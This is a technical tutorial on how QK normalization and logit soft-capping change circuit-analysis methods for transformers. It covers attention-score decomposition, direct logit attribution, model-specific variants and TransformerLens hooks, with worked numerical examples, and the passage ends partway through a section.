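# Circuit analysis of transformers with QK normalization and logit soft-capping

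## Background: the linear calculations that circuit analysis relies on

Circuit analysis tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by tracing it to particular components and the connections between them. Most of it deals with transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and much of it relies on three calculations. The first determines from a model's weights what one unit of an attention layer (a "head") will attend to. The second splits an attention score, the number that governs how much one position in a text draws on another, among its causes. The third splits an output logit, the number a model gives to a candidate next word, among the components that produced it.

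These calculations work because the relevant parts of a plain transformer's computation are linear or close to it, so the output can be split into a sum of contributions from each part of the input. QK normalization and soft-capping, which developers adopted mainly to keep training stable, each add a nonlinear step to one of those parts of the computation.

### The residual stream and the attention score

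A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, predicts the next token. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions, and the layers between them, called MLPs, process each position separately. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of transformers on this fact.

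An attention layer contains several heads working in parallel. Write x_i for the vector a head receives at position i. The head multiplies it by a matrix W_Q to get a query, q_i = W_Q x_i, and multiplies the vector at each position j up to and including i by a matrix W_K to get a key, k_j = W_K x_j. The attention score, also called an attention logit, is their dot product divided by the square root of d_h, the number of coordinates in a query or key:

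s_ij = q_i · k_j / sqrt(d_h) = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j / sqrt(d_h)

The softmax then turns the scores for position i into positive weights that sum to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

These weights are the attention pattern. The head uses them to average the value vectors W_V x_j, then multiplies the result by W_O and adds it to the residual stream at position i.

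The attention score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either the query-side x_i or the key-side x_j when the other is held fixed. Both of the analyst's calculations on attention rely on this property.

### Reading a head from its weights

The score depends on the head's weights only through the product W_Q^T W_K, which Elhage and colleagues write as W_QK. This matrix summarises what they call the QK circuit, the part of a head that determines where it attends. The matrix is as wide as the residual stream, but its rank is at most d_h, often 64 or 128, because the query and key vectors have only d_h entries.

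In a one-layer model without MLPs, the stream that a head reads contains little besides token embeddings. Multiplying W_QK by the embedding matrix on both sides therefore gives a table with one row and one column per token in the vocabulary, where each entry is the score (up to the factor sqrt(d_h)) between two tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues searched for large values in these tables and in matching tables of what each head writes once it attends, and found small rules about which earlier token raises the probability of which continuation. They could also predict mistakes from the weights. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the two tables cannot represent a dependence on all three tokens together.

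In deeper layers, the rows and columns have to represent something other than tokens, and position also affects the score. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed rotary position encoding in *RoFormer*. This method rotates each query and key by an amount that depends on its position, so the score becomes x_i^T W_Q^T R_τ W_K x_j / sqrt(d_h), where the rotation matrix R_τ depends only on the distance τ between the two positions. R_τ is fixed at any one distance, so the score is still bilinear and the analyst has one QK matrix per distance.

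Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used this form in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split W_Q and W_K in a four-layer model of 67 million parameters into simple pieces, each sensitive to a single direction in the stream, which makes W_QK a sum over pairs of one query piece and one key piece. In several heads in layer 1, the same pair had a strong positive interaction at short distances and a weak or negative one further away. Based on the weights, these heads should attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece from the running model did sharply reduce attention to recent tokens in those heads, while removing other query pieces made no visible difference. The prediction also required data on the usual sign of each piece's activation, because two negative inputs multiply to a positive score and the weights alone don't determine which signs occur.

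### Splitting an attention score

Suppose the analyst has written the vector at position i as a sum of parts a_1 + a_2 + …, and the vector at position j as b_1 + b_2 + …. Multiplying out gives

s_ij = Σ_m Σ_n a_m^T W_Q^T W_K b_n / sqrt(d_h)

with one term for each pair of a query-side part and a key-side part. The parts can be the outputs of earlier layers. More often now they are features, recurring directions that a sparse autoencoder (a small auxiliary network) finds in the stream; *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, a paper of January 2026, writes out the double sum over feature pairs together with its bias terms.

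For example, a head with d_h = 4 might have two query-side parts that contribute (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0) to the query, and two key-side parts that contribute (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0) to the key. After division by √d_h = 2, the four pairwise terms are 6, 0, 1 and 2, which sum to a score of 9. Doubling the first query-side part changes its two terms to 12 and 0, leaves the other two unchanged, and raises the score to 15.

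Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied the expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Their prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". In the heads that carried the name forward, the leading terms suggested a search for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features only from the key side of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, also used linearity to measure how much of the score the identified features leave unexplained.

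The expansion explains an attention score, but as Kamath and colleagues point out, a score alone does not determine the attention pattern. A position can have a high score and still receive little attention because another position has a higher one.

### Constants drop out of the softmax

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same constant C to every score multiplies each exponential in the softmax by exp(C), and this factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator. For example, scores of 9, 8 and 6 give weights of 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 percent, as do scores of 3, 2 and 0 or 109, 108 and 106.

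Part of an attention score can be large yet have no effect on the attention pattern. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits each query into an average query and a token-specific part, and does the same for keys, which gives four terms. In a head without rotary encoding, the two terms that involve the average key have the same value at every position for a given query, so the softmax removes them. The other two terms determine the attention pattern. One combines the average query with the specific key and picks out tokens the head favours whatever the query. The other combines the specific query with the specific key. Sorting terms by size alone may therefore put a term with no effect at the top of the list.

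Multiplying the scores does change the attention weights. Doubling scores of 9, 8 and 6 raises the first weight from 70.5 to 87.9 percent. Bushnaq and colleagues standardize their interaction strengths within each head, arguing that differences in average and scale between heads are irrelevant because each head has its own softmax. This is right for the average but seems too strong for the scale, since a head with larger scores attends more sharply, and standardizing hides this.

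The same cancellation happens at the model's output, where a softmax turns the logits for all candidate tokens into probabilities. A component that raises every logit by 5 doesn't change the probabilities. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of how DeepMind's Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions, therefore subtracts the mean logit before measuring a component's effect. It takes the mean over either the whole vocabulary or the available answers.

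### Direct logit attribution

After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token, to produce one output logit per token. Direct logit attribution splits a logit into a sum of contributions, one from each component. The only obstacle to this split is the normalization, which is nonlinear.

Most recent models use RMSNorm, which comes from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. For a vector z with n coordinates, and with the small constant ε that implementations add to avoid division by zero,

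RMS(z) = sqrt((z_1^2 + … + z_n^2) / n + ε)

RMSNorm(z) = g ⊙ z / RMS(z)

Here ⊙ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and the gain g is a learned multiplier for each coordinate. Ignoring ε, the normalized vector has length sqrt(n) before multiplication by g, so doubling z does not change the output. LayerNorm, the older variant used in GPT-2, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a bias.

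The gain is linear, and so is subtracting the mean; an analyst can fold both into the next weight matrix. That leaves division by a single number. The usual remedy is to record that number, ρ, when the model runs and then treat it as a constant. Component c then contributes

w_v · (g ⊙ c) / ρ

to the logit of token v, where w_v is that token's row of W_U. The contributions of all components, including the embedding, add up exactly to the logit, apart from any bias. Splitting a normalized quantity in this way, with the normalizing factor held at its observed value, is frozen-denominator attribution. The same device covers the normalization at the input of each attention layer. Every term in a given score then shares the same two divisors, one for each position, and their relative sizes do not change.

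Removing a component also changes ρ, so its contribution to a logit can differ from how much the logit would fall without it. Suppose the final stream is (2, 2, 2, 2), with RMS 2, the gain is one everywhere, and w_v is (3, 3, 0, 0). The logit is then 6, and a component that wrote (2, 0, 0, 0) contributes 3 of it. Removing that component lowers the RMS to 1.73, which scales up everything left over, so the logit drops only to 3.46. That is a fall of 2.54, which the contribution of 3 overstates by 18 percent.

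Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this gap for every attention head of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average discrepancy was 49 percent of the average size of the true direct effect, with a confidence interval from 30 to 66 percent. It was zero in a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that the changed scale compensates for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. That average was taken after clipping each token's value to between 0 and 100 percent, so it leaves out cases where the rescaling enlarged the effect. A baseline of this size is a useful comparison for the error that a soft cap adds to direct logit attribution.

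Even a perfect treatment of ρ would cover only the direct path from a component to the logits. It would omit any later heads that amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote, and any later MLPs that transform it. For heads in early layers, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks these omissions as more serious than the rescaling. The rescaling is roughly the same for all heads at a given step, so it doesn't change their ranking, but a head whose output becomes relevant only after an MLP has processed it will not show up at all.

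### Where the two modifications act

QK normalization rescales each query and key vector to a standard size before their dot product. In the common RMSNorm form, as *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives it,

q̂_i = γ_q ⊙ q_i / RMS(q_i)

k̂_j = γ_k ⊙ k_j / RMS(k_j)

s_ij = q̂_i · k̂_j / sqrt(d_h)

with learned gains γ_q and γ_k that are the same for every token. *SwiftQK* (2026) distinguishes a headwise version, which computes a separate RMS for each head, from a layerwise version, which computes one over the queries (or keys) of all heads together. Some designs instead divide by the vector's length, so that the result has length one.

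With QK normalization, the attention score is no longer bilinear, as the head from the earlier example shows. With gains of one and ε left out, its query (4, 2, 0, 0) and key (3, 3, 0, 0) give a normalized score of 1.90, compared with a plain score of 9. Doubling the first query-side part raised the plain score to 15, but it lowers the normalized score to 1.71 because it increases the divisor by a larger factor than the dot product.

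A soft cap is the function

cap(x) = c · tanh(x / c)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that follows its input near zero and levels off at -1 and 1. It leaves small values almost unchanged and keeps all values between -c and c. The technical report on Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) sets c to 50 for attention scores and to 30 for output logits. A raw score of 9 becomes a capped score of 8.90. A raw logit of 60 becomes a capped logit of 28.9.

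In the order of computation, with the modifications in capitals:

```
residual stream at positions i and j
  -> RMSNorm at the layer's input
  -> W_Q and W_K: query and key
  -> QK NORMALIZATION
  -> rotary rotation
  -> dot product / sqrt(d_h): attention score
  -> SOFT CAP on attention scores
  -> softmax: attention pattern
  -> weighted sum of values, then W_O, added to the stream
     (remaining layers)
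  -> final RMSNorm
  -> W_U: output logits
  -> SOFT CAP on output logits
  -> softmax: next-token probabilities
```

QK normalization is applied to the queries and keys before their dot product, so W_Q^T W_K no longer determines the attention score by itself. The methods for reading a head from its weights and for splitting a score into terms both have to change. A cap on attention scores is applied after the dot product, so the raw score still splits into pairwise terms, but the capped score that the softmax receives does not. Similarly, a cap on the output logits means that direct logit attribution can split the raw logits into a sum of contributions, but not the capped ones. It also means that adding the same constant to every logit can change the prediction. For example, under a cap of 30, raw logits of 10 and 12 end up 1.75 apart. If 20 is added to both, they end up 0.80 apart, whereas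 without the cap the difference would stay the same.

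## Find out which modification a model has and where it acts

QK normalization and soft-capping both address a training failure in which attention scores grow until a head puts nearly all its weight on one position. Developers disagree about the remedy, and some have changed it between releases of the same model family, so a model's name is weak evidence of which modifications it has or where they act. Reading the architecture code and running the model once is enough to find out.

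### How attention scores grow out of control

An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so scaling both by the same factor multiplies the score by the square of that factor. If every query and key doubles in length, the earlier scores of 9, 8 and 6 become 36, 32 and 24, and the first weight rises from 70.5 to 98.2 percent. If they triple in length, it rises to 99.99 percent. The softmax is then saturated, which means that small changes in the scores hardly affect its output. The derivative of a weight A with respect to its own score is A(1 - A), which falls from 0.21 to 0.018 and then to 0.0001. Training adjusts queries and keys through this derivative, so a saturated head receives very little signal about where else it should attend.

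Dehghani and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023 while training a 22-billion-parameter vision transformer, and solved it by applying LayerNorm to the queries and keys. Henry and colleagues had already normalized queries and keys in translation models in 2020. The tanh cap dates back to 2016, when Bello and colleagues used it in a network that learned to solve routing problems by reinforcement learning, to keep the network from settling on one choice too early.

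Few groups have the resources to study failures at 22 billion parameters. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that small models fail in the same way at high enough learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. They trained GPT-2-style models of various sizes on web text, by default for 100,000 steps of 256 sequences each, at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Without LayerNorm on queries and keys, the learning rate at which training diverged fell as the models grew. With it, models reached a low loss even at high learning rates, including a 1.2-billion-parameter model at 0.3.

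To compare learning-rate sweeps, they measured how far each run's final loss was above the best loss and averaged this gap over learning rates. For runs that diverged, they used the loss before training. Normalization reduced the average gap considerably, but the gap still grew with model size. They also predicted from the trend in smaller models that a larger one would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and a training run confirmed this.

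The scores grew because the queries and keys became longer. Wortsman and colleagues found no sign that the vectors also became more aligned, and they suspect the growth comes from the scores' quadratic dependence on the size of the weights. QK normalization directly addresses this by discarding each vector's length and keeping its direction.

A cap bounds the attention scores but not the size of the queries and keys. Attention can still saturate under a cap. With a cap of 50, for example, one score can be 45 and another 35, and that gap of 10 gives the higher one 99.995 percent of the weight the two share.

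The output logits can fail in a different way, by drifting to very negative values late in training. Wortsman and colleagues prevented this with z-loss, a penalty on the squared logarithm of the softmax denominator, and did not test a cap. The ablations in the *Gemma 2* report don't test the model's caps either, so the report doesn't measure how much the output cap helps.

### Normalization, capping and both together

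Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Methods of Improving LLM Training Stability*, compared the remedies in one 830-million-parameter model with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer. They trained each variant at six learning rates from 0.006 to 0.08 and recorded whether it diverged. They then trained the more stable variants on 200 billion tokens at an ordinary learning rate of 0.0003 and measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token; lower is better). The perplexities have a 95 percent confidence interval of ±0.1.

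| Variant | Highest learning rate without divergence | Perplexity at the ordinary rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain attention | 0.006 | 11.19 |
| Soft cap of 50 on attention scores | 0.04 | 11.24 |
| QK normalization | 0.04 | 10.84 |
| QK normalization and soft cap | 0.06 | 11.00 |
| Normalization after the query, key and value projections, none before them | 0.06 | 10.85 |

Capping and normalization gave the same protection against divergence, but only normalization also improved the model at an ordinary learning rate. Combining them allowed a learning rate 1.5 times higher. This increase is one step on a coarse grid, tested with a single random seed, so the exact factor is unreliable. The combination had slightly worse perplexity than normalization alone, though the confidence intervals overlap.

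A simpler remedy, halving every attention score before the softmax, only raised the limit to 0.008. Scores that keep growing can still become too large after halving, whereas a cap compresses them more as they grow. Rybakov and colleagues also added normalization after two other linear layers whose outputs had grown during divergence. This did not improve stability further, which suggests that the queries and keys were the main cause.

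Some architectures depend on QK normalization more than others. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues trained 26 comparable models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with different combinations of architectural features. Training consistently diverged before 140 billion tokens when they normalized each layer's output instead of its input and left out QK normalization. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, also normalize layer outputs, and both have QK normalization.

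The same experiments give a reason to leave QK normalization out. Replacing OLMo 3's QK normalization and output normalization with ordinary input normalization raised the score on HELMET, a benchmark of long-text tasks, by 6 points at a length of 32,000 tokens. Adding both features to the Llama 3 architecture lowered the score by 3.8 points. These comparisons change two things at once, but Bertsch and colleagues attribute more of the effect to the presence of QK normalization than to its variant or the placement of the other norms. Cohere dropped QK normalization from its Tiny Aya models because of problems with long contexts, according to one of the developers, who told Raschka, a writer who publishes comparisons of open architectures. So even a recent model may lack QK normalization.

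### Which models have which modification

Implementations of QK normalization differ in which coordinates enter the RMS and in which coordinates share a gain, and these two differences are easy to confuse. In the per-head form (called headwise in the background section), the RMS covers one head. In the full-width form (layerwise), it covers all heads, so a head's divisor also depends on the other heads' queries or keys.

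Bertsch and colleagues write the per-head form with a separate gain vector for each head, but two implementations share the gains across heads. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026), a listing of the attention code in an open-source library for inspecting models, shows one gain vector of d_h entries for queries and one for keys, both used by every head in the layer. Raschka's code for Qwen 3 style attention does the same. The full-width gain has an entry for every coordinate of every head, so each head has its own gains. Wortsman and colleagues tried both forms and got better results from per-head normalization with shared gains.

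| Model | QK normalization | Gain | Order | Norm before the attention layer | Soft caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | None | n/a | n/a | Yes, and another after it | 50 on attention scores, 30 on output logits |
| Gemma 3 | Per head | Shared by the heads | Before rotary encoding | Yes, and another after it | None |
| OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 | Full width | Separate entries for each head | Before rotary encoding | No, only after it | None |
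| OLMoE | Full width | Separate entries for each head | Before rotary encoding | Yes | None |
| Qwen 3 | Per head | Shared by the heads | Before rotary encoding | Yes | None |

Gemma 3 replaced Gemma 2's attention cap with QK normalization and dropped the output cap, so methods written for one model don't carry over to the other. Gemma models, unlike OLMo 3, store each RMSNorm gain as an offset from one, according to a comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/pretrained/weight_conversions/olmo3.py* (2026). A stored value of 0.2 in Gemma 3 therefore means a gain of 1.2. Raschka reports that Qwen3-Next has a similar zero-centred gain.

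Other open families follow the same patterns. Marin 32B has the per-head form, and the Apertus models combine QK normalization with a norm before the attention layer, as Qwen 3 does. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*, which describes the library's support for each family, covers Gemma 1 to 3 but not Gemma 4, so the best starting point for analysing Gemma 4 is its own architecture code. Written descriptions can also be wrong. The same page calls OLMo 2's normalization per-head, but it is full-width in the library's attention code and according to Bertsch and colleagues. The shape of the gain vector shows which form a model uses.

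The column on the preceding norm shows whether an analyst needs to multiply a norm's gain into W_Q and W_K before reading the weights. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 have no norm before the attention layer, so there is no gain to include. In these two models, however, TransformerLens stores the gain of the norm after the attention layer as `ln1`, the name it otherwise uses for the norm before it. Multiplying that gain into W_Q would give a matrix the model never uses.

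### Why the order relative to rotary encoding matters

Rotary encoding preserves the length of each query and key, so dividing by the RMS before or after the rotation gives the same result. The order matters for the gain, because the gain stretches some coordinates more than others.

Every model in the table that normalizes queries and keys applies the gain before the rotation, so the score still depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens, and the analyst can still use one rotation matrix per distance. If the rotation came first, the score would depend on the tokens' absolute positions. For example, a pair of query coordinates might be (1, 0), with gains of 2 and 1, at a position that calls for a quarter turn. Applying the gain first gives (2, 0) and then (0, 2). Rotating first gives (0, 1), which the gain leaves unchanged. With the rotation first, the query's length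 would therefore vary with its position, from 2 where there is no rotation to 1 after a quarter turn.

### QK-Clip changes the weights and leaves the computation alone

Moonshot AI used a different method, QK-Clip, for Kimi K2, which it released in 2025. QK-Clip acts only during training. After each weight update, the training code looks up the largest attention score that each head produced on the current batch. If that score exceeds a threshold, which Moonshot set to 100, the code shrinks the head's query and key weights so that the score would have equalled the threshold. For example, if a head's largest score is 400, the code halves both W_Q and W_K, which scales the score by 1/4. All heads share the rotary part of the key, so the code leaves that part unchanged and applies the whole factor on the query side.

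The only trace QK-Clip leaves in the finished model is smaller weights. It adds no division or tanh to the forward pass, so by itself it leaves the attention score bilinear, and the product of the stored W_Q and W_K already includes its effect. Kimi K2 also compresses each token's vector before building queries and keys from it and, like DeepSeek-V3, normalizes the compressed vectors. An analyst has to account for that normalization, which is part of the attention design and separate from QK-Clip.

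Some OLMo models have an optional `clip_qkv` setting, which does something different despite its similar name. It clamps each coordinate of the queries, keys and values to a fixed range every time the model runs. TransformerLens skips this clamp when it runs the first OLMo models through its newer interface, on the grounds that typical thresholds of 100 or more rarely take effect. An analyst who finds this field set should check that no coordinate reaches the threshold on the prompts under study.

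### What TransformerLens records

TransformerLens names points in a model's computation, called hooks, where an analyst can read or replace the current value. Its older interface, HookedTransformer, runs its own implementation of each architecture. The newer one, TransformerBridge, which the library's current introduction uses, wraps the Hugging Face model.

In HookedTransformer, the order of operations is visible in the attention code:

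| Hook | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `hook_q`, `hook_k` | Queries and keys straight after W_Q and W_K, before QK normalization |
| `hook_rot_q`, `hook_rot_k` | Queries and keys after QK normalization and rotary encoding |
| `hook_attn_scores` | Attention scores after the soft cap and the mask that hides later positions |
| `hook_pattern` | Attention weights after the softmax |

Scores computed from queries and keys before normalization can be misleading. For the normalized example head from the background section, `hook_q` and `hook_k` give a score of 9. The model uses 1.90, which `hook_rot_q` and `hook_rot_k` give if there is no rotation between the two positions. Changes made at `hook_q` also pass through the normalization, so doubling the whole query there has no effect on the scores.

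HookedTransformer has no hook for the raw score in a capped model. The analyst can recompute it as the dot product of the rotated query and key, divided by the model's attention scale. Inverting the cap on a recorded score is less reliable because of rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, neighbouring values just below 50 are 0.25 apart. Under a cap of 50, a recorded value of 49.5 corresponds to a raw score of about 132, and 49.75 to about 150. A value that rounds to 50 has no finite inverse.

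The library also has a `QK` property, which multiplies W_Q by the transpose of W_K to give the matrix for reading a head from its weights. A comment in the code justifies this on the grounds that the product of key and query contains no nonlinearity, but QK normalization adds one. The property leaves out the normalization and its gains without warning. It also leaves out the rotary encoding and the division by sqrt(d_h), which plain heads have too.

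TransformerBridge follows the same hook conventions as HookedTransformer. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.position_embeddings_attention module*, `hook_q` and `hook_k` record values after the projection, `hook_rot_q` and `hook_rot_k` after rotary encoding, and `hook_attn_scores` before the softmax. To match HookedTransformer, `hook_attn_scores` should also come after the cap, but the description mentions only the softmax, so the hook's position is worth checking directly in a capped model.

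The interfaces differ more in their weights. TransformerBridge keeps the weights as Hugging Face publishes them, so W_Q and W_K don't include the gain of the norm before the attention layer. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* documents a compatibility mode that reproduces the older processing. By default, this mode folds norm gains into the next weights and centres the unembedding matrix. Centring preserves the model's predictions only if no soft-cap follows. In hybrid models such as Qwen3-Next, which mix ordinary attention with other layer types, the `QK` property returns matrices only for the attention layers, so an index into the result may not match the layer number.

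### Confirm the variant in one forward pass

The checks below need the model's configuration file, the shapes of its stored weights and one short prompt. The model should run on the prompt in 32-bit precision, because 16-bit rounding can hide a cap's effect on ordinary scores.

1. Look for caps in the configuration. In Gemma 2's Hugging Face file the fields are `attn_logit_softcapping` and `final_logit_softcapping`. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/config/HookedTransformerConfig.py* (2026) names them `attn_scores_soft_cap` and `output_logits_soft_cap`, where -1.0 means that the model has no cap.

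2. Look for stored weights named `q_norm` and `k_norm`. Configuration files often have no field for QK normalization, because the architecture's code always applies it. HookedTransformer has a setting called `use_qk_norm`, but its code for the OLMo models adds the normalization through a separate branch that applies when the setting is off. The shapes identify the form. In a model with 32 query heads, 8 key heads and d_h = 128, per-head gains have 128 entries each, while full-width gains have 4,096 for queries and 1,024 for keys.

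3. Compare the length of `hook_q` with the length of `hook_rot_q` for one head at several positions. Rotation preserves length, so equal lengths mean that no QK normalization took place. A ratio that varies from position to position indicates normalization, even if the design has no gain and so left no stored weight. A ratio that is the same everywhere indicates a fixed scaling, which some long-context versions of rotary encoding include. To confirm the form, divide `hook_q` by its RMS, computed first over the one head and then over all heads, and multiply by the gain. The version whose length matches `hook_rot_q` is the one the model uses. If neither matches, the gain may be an offset from one, or the model may apply it after the rotation.

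4. Recompute a raw attention score from `hook_rot_q` and `hook_rot_k` and compare it with `hook_attn_scores`. Where several query heads share a key head, as in most recent models, the calculation needs the matching pair. If the model has no cap, the two numbers agree. If it has one, the recorded score should equal c · tanh(raw / c), and a recorded score that equals the raw one instead means that the hook comes before the cap. Small scores are a poor test: with a cap of 50, a raw score of 3 changes by only 0.004, while a raw score of 25 becomes 23.1. Comparisons with a separate Hugging Face run need some tolerance too, since TransformerLens warns of differences around 0.001 when that run uses the default attention implementation.

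5. Compare the output of the unembedding matrix with the logits the model returns. TransformerBridge records the former at `hook_unembed`. In Gemma 2 that hook should hold raw logits, and each returned logit should equal 30 · tanh(raw / 30). Identical numbers mean that the model doesn't cap its output.

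## Read a head from its weights when queries and keys are normalized

With QK normalization, a head's weights still determine its attention scores, but the matrix W_Q^T W_K alone no longer does. The score is a bilinear expression divided by two numbers, one depending only on the query token and the other only on the key token. An analyst can compute all three without running the model on a prompt, at least for the first layer.

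### A numerator and two factors

Take the per-head form of RMSNorm and leave out the small constant ε. Let Γ_q and Γ_k be diagonal matrices holding the gains γ_q and γ_k, and let R_τ be the rotary rotation at distance τ. Dividing a vector by its RMS means dividing by a single number, which can move outside the dot product:

s_ij = N_ij / (ρ_i κ_j)

N_ij = x_i^T W_Q^T Γ_q R_τ Γ_k W_K x_j / sqrt(d_h)

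ρ_i = RMS(W_Q x_i)

κ_j = RMS(W_K x_j)

N_ij is the numerator, ρ_i the query factor and κ_j the key factor. The numerator is bilinear and, apart from the gains, equals the plain head's score. The factors are nonlinear but simple. The query factor satisfies ρ_i^2 = x_i^T W_Q^T W_Q x_i / d_h, and κ_j has the same form with W_K in place of W_Q. A normalized head's scores therefore depend on W_Q^T W_Q and W_K^T W_K as well as on one matrix per distance, which is all a plain head's scores depend on.

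*QK-Normed MLA* derives the same split for models that save memory by storing a short compressed vector for each earlier token instead of its keys. With the split, these models can apply key normalization without the full keys, using one extra number per token and key head, 1/κ_j. For the coordinates without rotary encoding, the resulting scores equal the explicitly normalized ones except for rounding.

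### What the numerator still determines

Both factors are positive, so the score has the same sign as the numerator. For a given query, ρ_i is the same for every key, so the ranking of keys depends on N_ij / κ_j. An analyst therefore needs the key factors, but not the query factors, to find which tokens a head scores highest for a given query. Ranking queries for a given key depends instead on N_ij / ρ_i.

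A small table shows how much the key factors matter. Suppose a head has d_h = 4, gains of one and no rotation between the two positions. Two query tokens and three key tokens have these vectors:

| Token | Role | Vector | RMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dr" | Query | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 2 |
| "in" | Query | (3, 3, -1, -1) | 2.24 |
| "Smith" | Key | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| "Paris" | Key | (2, 2, -2, -2) | 2 |
| "the" | Key | (8, 6, 0, 0) | 5 |

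The token-by-token table of numerators, which is also the table for a plain head with the same weights, has "the" as the top key in both rows:

| Numerators | "Smith" | "Paris" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dr" | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| "in" | 2 | 8 | 21 |

Dividing each entry by its row's query factor and its column's key factor gives the scores the normalized head uses:

| Normalized scores | "Smith" | "Paris" | "the" |
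|---|---|---|---|
| "Dr" | 2.00 | 0 | 1.40 |
| "in" | 0.89 | 1.79 | 1.88 |

Normalization changes the top key for "Dr" from "the" to "Smith". A plain head would put more than 99.99 percent of its attention on "the", while the normalized head puts 59 percent on "Smith" and 33 percent on "the". For "in", the top key is still "the", but its lead over "Paris" falls from 13 to 0.09. The key for "the" had large numerators mainly because the key vector was long, and normalization removes that advantage.

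With gains of one, a normalized score is sqrt(d_h) times the cosine of the angle between query and key. In a head with d_h = 128, the score can't exceed 11.3, however large the dot product was before normalization. Unequal or larger gains change this limit, and therefore how concentrated the attention can become.

Normalization also makes a table's rows easier to compare. Elhage and colleagues warned that entries in different rows of a plain table are not comparable, because each row belongs to a different query, and they saw no clearly right way to put the rows on one scale. In a normalized head, every query has the same length before the gain, which fixes each row's scale. The rows can still differ by a constant that the softmax ignores, and subtracting each row's mean removes it.

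### The size of the weights no longer measures a head's strength

Multiplying W_Q by 10 multiplies both N_ij and ρ_i by 10, so every score stays the same. Rescaling W_K also leaves the scores unchanged. The size of W_Q^T W_K, whether measured by its largest singular value or by the sum of its squared entries, depends on these arbitrary scales, so it can't be used to measure or rank how strongly heads with per-head normalization attend.

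In a head without QK normalization, the size of the product of W_Q and W_K matters, but how that size is split between the two matrices is arbitrary. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) multiplied a head's W_Q by a constant and divided its W_K by the same constant. This left every output unchanged but altered measures of head importance based on gradient size. In 66 tests on language classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one in three. In one sentiment classifier, pruning by gradient size removed partly different heads from the two equivalent versions, and their accuracies afterwards were 50.9 and 94.8 percent.

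Kim tested heads without QK normalization. Adding it allows more errors of this kind, because W_Q can then change size without a compensating change in W_K. Doubling W_Q halves its gradient, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change even though the model computes the same function.

The invariance breaks down at very small weights, where ε matters. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, proved that an input's scale cancels exactly when ε is zero. Otherwise, the score's sensitivity to that scale is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the scale. With their ε of 10^-6, a query with an RMS of 0.01 before normalization gets scores 0.5 percent smaller than the formula without ε gives. With an RMS of 0.001, the scores are 29 percent smaller. For a head with queries this small, ε is worth including in the calculation.

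### The divisor of the earlier RMSNorm cancels

Most models with QK normalization also normalize the residual stream before the attention layer. If z_i is the stream and g is that norm's gain, the head receives x_i = g ⊙ z_i / RMS(z_i). RMS(z_i) cancels because it divides both the numerator and ρ_i, but g remains because it changes the direction of the vector.

A plain score has two divisors, RMS(z_i) and RMS(z_j), which all heads in the layer share. In a normalized head, ρ_i and κ_j replace them. With per-head normalization, these values differ from head to head, so an analyst can no longer record one divisor per position and reuse it across the layer.

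The change also affects what can influence a score. Suppose an earlier layer writes a large vector to the stream in a direction that W_Q maps to zero. In a plain head, this vector raises RMS(z_i) and shrinks all of the head's scores for that query. In a normalized head, it has no effect on the scores, because it adds nothing to the query and RMS(z_i) cancels.

The cancellation requires that W_Q and W_K have no bias terms. A query W_Q x_i + b_Q doesn't scale with x_i, so analyzing a model with such biases requires the actual value of RMS(z_i). Values keep the divisor of the earlier norm because they don't go through QK normalization.

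OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 don't normalize the residual stream before attention, so without QK normalization, the stream's size would scale every attention score.

### Fold the gains into the numerator only

An analyst can fold two sets of gains into W_Q and W_K, and they need different treatment.

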